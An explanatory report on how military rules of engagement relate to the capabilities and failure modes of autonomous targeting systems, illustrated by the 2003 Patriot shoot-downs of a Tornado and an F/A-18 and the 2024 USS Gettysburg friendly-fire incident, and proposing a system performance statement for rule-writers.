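# Matching rules of engagement to what autonomous targeting systems can do and how they fail

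## What rules of engagement and autonomous targeting systems are

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives that authorise or limit the use of force in a military operation and specify which commanders can authorise which actions. An autonomous targeting system is a weapon system that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human action. Some air-defence missile batteries have such a mode, and certain drones and anti-ship missiles reportedly do too. ROE are written on the assumption that the people and equipment operating under them can make certain distinctions, such as between a soldier and a farmer or a fighter jet and an airliner. When sensors and software make these distinctions, the safety of the rules depends on how well the equipment performs, and jamming, decoys, faults and software updates all change that performance.

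### The rules and their authors

Armed forces keep most real ROE secret. The United States' standing rules are classified SECRET, according to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for American military lawyers. Outsiders can study templates. NATO's is MC 362/1, a document of the alliance's Military Committee. The public one is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which contains a menu of model rules that any country can use. Tobias Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, names both as a basis for drafting ROE.

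Officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States spent three years drafting the Sanremo handbook because students on international courses kept arriving either knowing little about ROE or knowing a secret national set they could not discuss. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *2024 Provisional Program ROE* (2024) still asked participants to read the handbook before the course began.

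A rule in this scheme is usually a single sentence with blanks. Rule 30 A, for example, permits attack on declared hostile forces and other military objectives within an area that the drafter fills in. According to Cole and colleagues, if the ROE do not mention a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. The 2009 menu has no series for autonomous weapons, so a drafter who wants one has to write it under a spare number. Some countries treat ROE as guidance to their forces, while others treat them as lawful commands.

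Sources differ slightly on who drafts rules of engagement. Vestner says that drafters are usually military legal advisers. Cole and colleagues say that operations or plans staff should draft the rules, with the legal adviser as principal assistant, but note that practice varies among nations. They also suggest a planning cell of operations staff, legal and policy advisers, and specialists in land, air, sea, space or cyber operations, but they don't list anyone whose job is to test sensors or software.

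National authorities approve rules of engagement, or the governing body of an organisation such as the United Nations does so with national agreement. In a coalition, each country approves the rules for its own forces, so two ships in the same formation can have different permissions.

### How a commander gets a rule changed

A commander who finds the rules unsuitable sends a request, the ROEREQ message, to higher headquarters. The request must explain why the new rule is necessary and what will happen if headquarters refuses it. Headquarters answers with a ROEAUTH message, which grants or denies each rule. The commander then issues a ROEIMP message to put the granted rules into effect, and may add restrictions or withhold some of the rules. Every message repeats the full list of rules in force, so a unit needs to keep only the latest one.

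Cole and colleagues illustrate the exchange with an invented embargo at sea. Warships of a neighbouring state, Bravo, harass the force while smugglers work from Bravo's territorial waters. The commander asks for permission to use force against anyone who forcibly interferes with the mission, and for permission to enter Bravo's waters. The superior grants the rule on interference and refuses entry, because the UN Secretary-General has diplomacy pending. (The model reply contains a slip: its opening paragraph grants rule 20 C, which was already in force, while the list beneath grants 20 D. Two staff officers would sort that out by telephone. Software that took its permissions from the message could not.)

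The approving authority can also "retain" a rule, which means it appears in the list but cannot be used until a named commander activates it, for one case or for a stated period, area or mission. That commander can approve it by the quickest means available and confirm it formally afterwards. Any commander may restrict the use of rules already issued without requesting permission, but none may exceed them.

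### From the law down to the soldier's card

Rules of engagement (ROE) may be stricter than the law of armed conflict but never looser. For example, the law forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but a government may forbid any attack with foreseeable harm to civilians. Andrew Carswell, a former military lawyer who worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross, observed that treaty and customary law does not translate easily into coherent guidance for troops.

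The documents below the ROE are progressively narrower and more practical. The examples in the table follow an imagined unit that launches loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it) against enemy radars.

| Document | What it settles | Example for the radar-hunting unit |
|---|---|---|
| International and national law | Limits that no order can lift | A purely civilian airport radar is not a lawful target |
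| ROE | What force the unit may use, against what, and with whose approval | The unit may attack enemy air-defence radars inside a named area |
| Targeting directive | Objects that are off limits or restricted, and tolerable damage to civilians and their property | A radar beside a hospital stands on the no-strike list |
| Tactical directive | Limits on a type of unit, mission or weapon | No loitering munition flies over the city |
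| Mission playbook | What crew and machine do in each foreseen situation | If satellite navigation fails, the munition turns back and the crew reports it |
| Soldier's card | The essentials, for each person to carry | Self-defence, warnings, aimed shots only |

A mission playbook is the set of instructions prepared for one mission, within the limits of the ROE. It has to exist in some form because, under the Sanremo scheme, ROE do not assign tasks or give tactical instructions. It is also the layer closest to the machine, since parts of it become settings in the software.

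Cole and colleagues provide a model checklist for planned attacks. It starts with whether the ROE and orders authorize the attack, followed by the no-strike list, military value and civilian harm. It has no question about how anyone knows that the target matches the description at the top of the form.

### How certain the shooter must be

Series 31 of the menu covers identification. Rule 31 A requires visual identification, with or without binoculars. Rule 31 C lets the drafter choose which of thirteen means of identification must agree, and how many. The thirteen include thermal imaging, acoustic analysis, the track's origin and behaviour, and identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that queries an aircraft electronically. A valid IFF reply marks the aircraft as friendly, but a missing reply does not prove it is hostile. Rule 31 D forbids the use of information from a source the drafter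 names, such as a sensor that has become unreliable.

ROE deal directly with sensors in the identification rules of Series 31, but only to a limited extent, because these rules specify a sensor but not how well it must be working. The series is also optional. Every set of ROE for armed conflict must include a rule on engaging hostile forces and a rule on neutrals, but Cole and colleagues only advise drafters to consider identification alongside them. They list identification for air operations but not for land or maritime ones.

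Two further terms concern certainty. The Sanremo glossary defines neither, so a staff that works from it has to write its own definitions into the order. Positive identification is the standard of certainty about a target's identity that the ROE require before an attack. For example, a crew that sees a hot engine under trees has detected a vehicle, but it does not have positive identification until further evidence shows that the vehicle is an enemy launcher and not a farm lorry.

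Weapons control status is an air-defence order that sets how certain a crew must be before firing. Take one unknown aircraft that gives no IFF reply:

- Under weapons free, the crew may fire, because nobody has identified the aircraft as friendly.
- Under weapons tight, the crew must wait until it has identified the aircraft as hostile.
- Under weapons hold, the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

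The status determines who is at risk when information is missing. Under weapons free, the rule treats a friendly pilot with a broken transponder as an enemy. The order is sensible where there are no friendly aircraft or the equipment that identifies them is reliable, and dangerous otherwise.

### How an autonomous targeting system reaches an engagement

The loitering munition from the table is a simple example of the sequence. Its receiver detects a transmission against the background noise. Software measures properties of the signal, such as its frequency and pulse pattern, and classifies it as a kind of radar. It then compares that result with a target profile, the set of technical indicators that people loaded before launch, together with any limits on area and time. If everything matches, the munition dives.

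A system that works from camera images goes through the same steps, but a trained model often does the classification. The model typically gives each object a score for each class it was trained to recognize, and somebody has to choose the score at which an object counts as a match. Lowering that threshold makes the system attack more things that are not targets, while raising it makes the system miss more real targets. In either design, an early mistake affects the later steps. If the classifier labels a bus as a missile launcher, the comparison with the profile will return the wrong answer even if the comparison itself works correctly.

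People still decide what to attack, but they do so earlier and in general terms. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that humans choose types of target in advance, and the weapon selects a particular object of that type during the attack. They add that this does not require artificial intelligence. Some classifications even count landmines as autonomous weapons.

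Decision-support software can also do the detecting and classifying, and it can rank targets or suggest a weapon. A false identification by an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack unless something intervenes, but with decision-support software a person must accept the output and act on it before anyone is harmed. This safeguard can weaken because people tend to trust automated outputs over their own judgment. With a remotely piloted drone, a person at a console watches the video, picks the target and releases the weapon over a radio link. Jamming the link cuts the drone off from the person who decides. An autonomous weapon can continue without a link, which is one of the main reasons armed forces want it.

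These categories describe how equipment is used as much as the equipment itself. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, command and the ROE themselves can determine which category a system belongs to. A rule-writer who permits auto-fire in one zone and forbids it in another therefore makes the same system an autonomous weapon only in the first zone. National policies on human judgment limit how freely rule-writers can make that choice.

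### Rules that move by message, systems that change by the second

Cole and colleagues want commanders to review ROE continuously. They list the development of the mission, the intelligence picture, the enemy's tactics, political guidance and the law as possible reasons for a change. The condition of one's own equipment is not on the list, although a generous reader could include it in the "operational situation". They give no figure for how long a change takes, but a request that passes between headquarters with a written justification, and may have to wait on diplomacy as in the embargo example, will take longer than seconds.

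A jammer can disrupt a radar picture within seconds of being switched on. A software update between missions can, within hours, change what a classifier recognises, and the state may also have to conduct a new legal review of the modified weapon. AI systems are prone to fail in conditions they were not designed for, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that the faults sometimes become noticeable only after serious harm has occurred.

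ROE can be too slow for such weapons when a rule has to be loosened, because that takes a ROEREQ and a superior's consent. Tightening a rule takes only a commander's order, and a change of weapons control status can go out over the radio. A commander who knows that a sensor has gone bad can stop relying on it at once. But a battery on weapons hold may let through the missile it was there to stop, and few commanders will take that risk on a vague suspicion. Much of the delay that matters is the time it takes to find out that something is wrong.

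Vestner reports suggestions that an AI system might itself choose which ROE to apply as its environment changes. This would be faster than waiting for people to choose, but the system would judge its environment through the same sensors that the enemy is jamming or deceiving. It could therefore pick the wrong rule for the same reason that it picked the wrong target.

Vestner, who heads the security and law programme at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes the general case for ROE in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that rules for military AI have to be holistic, specific, and concrete yet flexible, and that ROE already are. They are holistic because they combine political, military and legal considerations and can include ethical ones, such as how much error and unpredictability is acceptable.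 They are specific because a staff can write different rules for different uses, such as weapons and medical systems, which need different limits. They are concrete because they address particular situations in a given mission, and flexible because they usually establish who, at each level of command, may change the parameters. For example, he suggests that ROE could confine a system to a zone or a list of tasks, require direct, shared or supervisory human control, impose time checks, or require an operator to refer a decision up the chain of command.

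This is a persuasive account of where such limits belong, and armed forces already know how to use ROE. Specialists are less sure that the traditional format of numbered rules can hold instructions specific to AI. Legal, military and technical experts considered this question at a workshop in November 2024. According to the Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025), they agreed that ROE remain foundational but that AI may need its own flexible directives, written for the context. Vestner takes a similar view, also treating ROE as one part of a family of directives. Moving detail into a lower-level document might well speed up changes, because a commander closer to the weapon could make them.

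Neither arrangement settles how the rule-writer learns that performance has changed. A rule that caps acceptable error is of little use unless someone knows the current error rate in that weather and against that enemy. Vestner partly addresses this in his Lieber Institute article, where he writes that ROE can require a system to flag unexpected events and an operator to report them to a superior. That should catch a dead sensor or a lost link, but it will miss a decoy that the classifier confidently identifies as a target, because the software detects nothing unusual to flag and the operator, perhaps many kilometres away, sees an ordinary engagement. Neither Vestner nor Cole and colleagues say who should report such a failure to the staff who write the rules.

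## Two shoot-downs of friendly aircraft: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Investigators published at least a summary of their findings on each loss, so outsiders can compare the assumptions about the sensors in the rules of engagement with the sensors' actual condition. Each time, somebody in the organisation already knew of a weakness in the equipment, but the people deciding whether to fire did not know enough about it.

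### How Patriot classified and fired

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, launchers and a control station. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* explains that the system's software classifies the objects the radar is tracking by speed, trajectory, altitude and response to IFF. The categories include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees these classifications as icons on a screen, so an operator who glances at the display sees the classification but not the evidence behind it.

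John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he calls the system's manual mode "semi-automatic" and notes that an operator can still stop an engagement in automatic mode. Engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is far more likely.

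When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq fired Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley believes Patriot's apparent success against the Scuds made the Army complacent. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the automatic mode, but it had no effect.

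The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq in 2003. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, which the board put at 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

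That ratio matters a great deal for any rule that lets a crew fire based on a label. If the software mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile (an invented figure), crews would see about four false missiles for every real one. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere.

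### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired. Their missile killed both airmen.

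US Central Command blamed a failure of the Tornado's transponder. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among eight contributory factors. It said they were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the system had classified as a missile.

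Those rules depended on the label being right. The criteria in Patriot's computer were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The rules also depended on friendly aircraft answering when queried. Patriot's software counted the lack of an IFF reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so when the crew queried the track and got no reply, they learned little beyond what the label already reflected, though the query must have felt like an independent check.

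IFF works in several modes, including Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado passed a Mode 4 check on the ground before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a type of power failure that the cockpit did not display. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but said only that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more probable. That caution seems right, since a transponder without power might not have answered in any mode.

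Other protections also failed to save the Tornado. Procedures existed for aircraft with failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew had to know about the failure to use them. An American battery commander told FlightGlobal that Patriot could not engage an unknown aircraft in a flight corridor even if its IFF was dead, because an airborne radar aircraft or the air operations centre should identify it. That rule protects a track that the software has labelled as an aircraft, but the Patriot crew saw this one as a missile. The return procedures also did not take into account where the Patriot batteries stood and which way their missiles would probably fly.

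The crew could have consulted battalion headquarters, but with difficulty, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they had to use a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion. Its summary says that the crew launched the missile. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a better view of the airspace.

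The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, says less than 10 seconds. They may be counting from different moments, but neither explains the figure. The difference matters when drafting a rule, because a crew with a minute can call the next battery and ask, whereas a crew with ten seconds can do little more than accept or reject what is on the screen. The British board believed that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, since the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

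### The Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

The new arrangement failed on 2 April, when a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary. One battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. Each report made the crews at the batteries and the centre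 more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

Hawley's version differs on two points. He writes that the system had reported a false track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference, and that there was no ballistic missile. The interceptor flew towards where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. He also says that the officer at the command centre never meant to order a launch. The officer said "Bring your launchers to ready", an instruction to prepare. The subordinate batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know they were in that mode or forgot under pressure.

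The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Central Command's summary does not explain why operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. Hawley offers an explanation, and he had access to the Army's investigation, but he wrote his account 14 years later and had been warning about automatic mode since 1992. If he is right about the false track, even a perfect IFF transponder on White's aircraft might not have helped, because there was no aircraft at the track's location to reply.

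On either account, people relied on a safeguard that was weaker than it looked. Agreement between two batteries is good evidence only if their errors have separate causes, and two nearby radars with the same design and software can both go wrong for the same reason. The standby order provided a second check only if everybody understood that returning a launcher to ready removed the last barrier to firing. Commanders had changed a rule because they no longer trusted the machine, but the change depended on a detail of its settings that an officer could forget.

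The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from engaging anything, even in self-defence, without specific permission from its controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that permission. Hawley writes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire. The Air Force still held engagement authority for Patriot when he wrote in 2017.

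A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command centre for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand undeserved because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### What supervising the machine did to the crews

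In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the commander of the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the investigation files, interviewing people and watching crews train.

The Army's own operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Hawley writes that software upgrades did not fully address the fault, and that information about it never reached training, tactics or unit procedures. The Army expected operators to make up for the software's errors, but nobody had tested whether they could. It also tended to put inexperienced people in the key positions and trained them with what its own investigators called "rote drills". The investigators concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a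 limited standard".

Hawley argues that supervising automation erodes an operator's skill in two ways. During a shift, an operator who only monitors loses track of the wider situation, notices trouble later and takes longer to step in. Over months and years, the operator also gets less hands-on practice and forgets how to do the automated job, and so is out of practice when the machine makes an error that a person needs to catch. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

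An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports the finding about lost skill but gives a different cause. According to the briefing, Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". Both causes could have been at work. A unit that neglected aircraft in training can add them back to the syllabus, but skill that fades because the machine does the work will keep fading unless operators regularly do the work themselves. Hawley gives the example of airline pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls and slowly lose hands-on skill. His project was a case study, not an experiment, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

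By 2017 the Army accepted that the system was not always right, had added oversight to the firing decision, and taught trainees to question the software's classifications. Hawley was still not satisfied, because training had not become much longer and crews still shot at simulated friendly aircraft too often when the Army tested new Patriot software a few years after the war. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley had recommended much the same in 2004, but by 2017 he doubted that people could reliably supervise a complex automated system at all. He still wants to keep automatic mode, because a person who had to approve each shot could not keep up with a mass missile attack.

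A rule that lets a system fire unless the operator objects depends on the operator recognising when the system has mislabelled a target, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had had little practice at this.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group of warships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which had come to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that was attacking ships with drones and missiles. In December 2025 the Navy published a partly redacted 152-page investigation. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and a report in Air Force Times describe it in detail. Neither gives the rules of engagement or the weapons control status in force that night, so the comparison here has to be with the assumptions the crew made and those built into its procedures.

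They assumed, first, that the cruiser knew the plan. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes on Yemen. Staff did not send the air-defence briefing to every unit involved. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, and the group switched some strike aircraft to defending the ships. The cruiser's captain told investigators that the switch surprised him. He had called his superiors to raise his concern.

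The ship also relied on Link 16, the radio network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, radar tracks and weapons information. An aircraft on a working Link 16 network reports its own position and identity, so a ship does not have to infer from a radar echo that the aircraft is friendly. Investigators found that the link's performance aboard Gettysburg had "noticeably degraded" over the preceding weeks and that the link had repeatedly dropped out. On the evening of the shoot-down, it was out from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m.

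IFF should have been a safeguard, but it had been failing on and off throughout the cruise. Sometimes the display showed stale information, and at other times it omitted replies from one encrypted mode or matched IFF returns to the wrong tracks. Several sailors knew about these faults and described them to investigators, but nobody had reported them properly up the chain of command. The sailors on watch at the time did not know that the system was not working. According to Air Force Times, investigators described those sailors' state of mind about Link 16 and IFF as "expectation and false belief".

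Radar coverage was also weaker than usual. The cruiser had to reduce its coverage while its helicopter landed, and did not restore it until shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft assigned to watch the same airspace had trouble with its radar.

Meanwhile, aircraft were returning to the carrier, and some radio messages went unacknowledged. The cruiser's watch believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's displays labeled two F/A-18s coming in to land "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship then identified them as Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Neither outlet reports who or what changed "unknown" to "missile", the step that a rule on positive identification is meant to control.

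The captain deliberately chose to fire, but the picture he acted on was wrong, partly because machines had built it from incomplete and stale data. Gettysburg launched two missiles at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The first F/A-18's crew saw a missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit, and rescuers recovered both aviators. The second crew lit their afterburners, and one of them kept a hand on the ejection handle. The other missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft-lengths behind them.

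The strike group's legal officer was the first on its staff to see that something was wrong, when friendly symbols appeared on what the display had shown as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a codeword for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain did not order anyone to cease fire or break off an engagement. The War Zone also reports that other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. A faster order might not have saved the first aircraft, since both missiles were in the air within about a minute. But the cruiser had also targeted a third F/A-18, and fortunately nobody fired at it during the delay.

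Investigators judged that the captain was wrong to fire, given everything he could have known at the time. They said his decision was neither responsible nor prudent, and that he had been able to understand and mitigate both the equipment faults and his crew's lack of proficiency. The Navy relieved him about a month after the incident. The investigators also wrote that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had constrained him, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting.

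Senior officers who briefed reporters put more weight on the equipment. One said the flaw in how IFF worked with Aegis, the computer system that runs air defence on these ships, was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". By then the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults. Yet the official press summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shoot-down to a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion, and does not mention Link 16, IFF or Aegis.

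The judgment on the captain is still defensible. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and IFF had failed several times, so he had reason to doubt that a track without a friendly label was an enemy. The equipment findings explain why he and his crew so easily failed to doubt it.

### What better rules could have changed

The table below pairs each main failure with a rule that might have helped. Official reviewers recommended two of these measures, a narrower missile profile and an IFF check after take-off. The others are inferences from the findings.

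| What went wrong | A rule that might have helped | What also needed repair or training |
|---|---|---|
| A descending Tornado fitted Patriot's broad missile profile | Base the profile on missiles the enemy is known to have | Software that separates aircraft from missiles more reliably |
| The Tornado's IFF failed without the crew knowing | Check every aircraft's IFF by challenge and reply after take-off | A cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure |
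| The battery lacked Mode 1 codes and a direct link to its battalion | Require a radio check with the neighbouring battery before firing, if time allows | The missing communications equipment |
| Bringing launchers to ready led to an automatic launch | Leave automatic mode before making any launcher ready | Officers who know what each mode does |
| Gettysburg's watch did not know that IFF was faulty | Report every IFF or Link 16 failure at once to the watch and the strike group | Corrected IFF and Aegis software |
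| The watch thought all friendly aircraft had landed | Ask the carrier which aircraft are still up before firing at an unknown track near it | Practice between ship and carrier before combat |
| No cease-fire order for almost five minutes | Let anyone who suspects friendly fire stop the shooting with the codeword | Rehearsal until people use the codeword without hesitating |

Most of these rules take time or reduce protection. If the object had really been an anti-radiation missile, a Patriot crew that stopped to make a radio call might have lost its radar and been killed. A cruise missile aimed at a carrier also leaves little time to talk. The Air Force's order of April 2003 is the extreme case. It made another shoot-down by Patriot much less likely but left troops on the ground with little protection from ballistic missiles. Commanders could accept that trade-off because few Iraqi missiles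 were coming. Against a better-armed enemy, the same order might have caused more deaths than it prevented.

The narrower missile profile seems to offer the best trade-off. Someone would have prepared it beforehand using intelligence about Iraq's weapons, so the crew would have had nothing extra to do in their minute, or their ten seconds. The enemy might have a missile nobody knew about, but a commander can weigh that risk in advance.

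It is harder to write rules for faults that give no warning. A fallback rule, set in advance to limit what a crew may do when a sensor becomes unreliable, takes effect only once someone knows about the problem. The Tornado's crew had a procedure for failed IFF but never used it, because nothing in the cockpit indicated that theirs had failed. A strict rule about faulty IFF would have met the same obstacle on Gettysburg, where the watch thought the equipment was fine. The head of the RAF's Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, seems to have recognised this problem. He asked for a warning that works in every failure mode, and for a check between each aircraft and a controller after take-off, which would reveal a dead transponder even if the warning failed.

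In both wars, people who worked with the IFF equipment knew it had faults, but commanders kept giving orders that relied on it. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises before 2003, and was "puzzled" that there had never been enough support to fix it properly. Sailors on Gettysburg had watched their IFF fail for weeks. When he signed off the investigation, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the Truman group, including the condition of its equipment. To make that assessment, a commander needs someone to report how well each system is working now and which of the current rules depend on it.

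## Stating what the system can recognise and how it fails

The US Army's own tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the finding never reached the crews' training or procedures. A performance statement would close that gap. In this document, whose name is unofficial, testers tell rule-writers what a system recognises, how often it errs and in which conditions. In April 2026, ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed a similar document, a "model card" that every military AI system would need before the Pentagon awards a contract. ARI argues that without model cards, staffs lack the information they need to exercise judgment when writing rules of engagement.

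### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), law professor Charles Trumbull describes an imaginary loitering munition that searches a chosen area for enemy armoured vehicles for a set period. In tests it recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles, but it also mistakes 10% of the school buses it detects for armoured vehicles. Trumbull uses the example to discuss the law. In practice, a commander could not predict from these two rates alone what share of the attacks would hit buses, because that also depends on how many vehicles of each kind are in the area.

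Suppose the munitions see each vehicle once and attack every one they flag, and there are enough of them to do so. In an area with 20 armoured vehicles and 5 school buses, they will attack on average 19.8 armoured vehicles and half a bus, so about 2% of attacks will hit buses. In a town with 2 armoured vehicles and 40 buses, they will attack on average 1.98 armoured vehicles and 4 buses, so about 67% of attacks will hit buses, even though the munitions' error rates are the same.

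The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for a day when worse conditions lower recognition to 80% and raise confusion to 20%.

| Vehicles in the area | Share of attacks that hit buses, at the tested rates (99% and 10%) | Share of attacks that hit buses, in worse conditions (80% and 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 armoured vehicles, 5 buses | about 2% | about 6% |
| 2 armoured vehicles, 40 buses | about 67% | about 83% |

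Traffic matters more here than weather. A 2% share can also make the risk seem smaller than it is. If the munition's errors are independent, it has a 41% chance of attacking at least one of the five buses in the first area, and it is almost certain to attack at least one bus in the town.

A manufacturer could combine the two rates into one accuracy figure, the share of all vehicles that the software labels correctly. That figure would be 97% in the first area and 90% in the town. The town figure is high, even though two out of three attacks there are directed at school buses, because it includes the 36 buses that the software correctly leaves alone.

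Trumbull's remedies are for the operator to let the munition fly only at night, when school buses are usually parked and empty, and to keep it at least 500 feet from known schools. These limits reduce how many buses the munition encounters and how many children are aboard. They do not reduce its tendency to confuse a bus with an armoured vehicle, and could conceivably increase it. A parked bus with a cold engine gives a heat sensor a different reading from a bus in afternoon traffic, so an operator who follows this advice needs results from night tests.

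### What the statement should contain

The entries below are for Trumbull's munition. Apart from his two rates, they are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target types | Four named types of tracked armoured vehicle |
| Conditions tested | Dry summer days, open farmland, flying height of 300 to 600 metres |
| Missed targets | 1% in the open, 20% under trees |
| False engagements by type of object | School buses 10%, farm tractors 3%, ambulances not tested |
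| Known confusions | Cannot tell an enemy vehicle from a friendly one of the same type |
| Number of trials | Given separately for each percentage above |
| Equipment and software | Software version 3.2, one named camera at factory settings |
| Uses ruled out | Towns, snow, any area with friendly armour |
| Expiry date | 31 March, or sooner if the software, the camera or the enemy's vehicles change |

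ARI's model card would cover much of this, including gaps in the training data, the conditions in which testers validated the system, those in which they expect it to do worse, and the uses for which it is not certified. ARI does not ask for an expiry date or for false engagements by type of object. The bus example shows why rule-writers need that breakdown, since a single figure for "civilian vehicles" would hide the errors on buses among thousands of ordinary cars that the software never misidentifies.

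"Not tested" is one of the more useful entries. A rule-writer who reads it can forbid attacks where ambulances are likely or ask for more trials, but one who finds a blank may assume there is no problem.

Known confusions need their own row because a weapon can work as designed and still hit the wrong target. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article, gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the strongest radio source in view and generally cannot tell a military source from a civilian one. A missile that destroys an airport radar has worked as designed, and such missiles would score close to 100% if testers measured only how often they reached the strongest source.

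The same article argues that reliability only has meaning for a particular task, place and user. A rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine who keeps the sand out will get better results than a novice. Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, argue that testers may have to try an AI system with people who have had different kinds of training, because its output often passes through a person before it has any effect. They also note that one algorithm can steer a vehicle in one product and help to pick targets in another. Reliability figures from the first use are poor evidence about the second. The statement should therefore make clear whether testers measured the software alone, the whole weapon, or the weapon with a typical crew.

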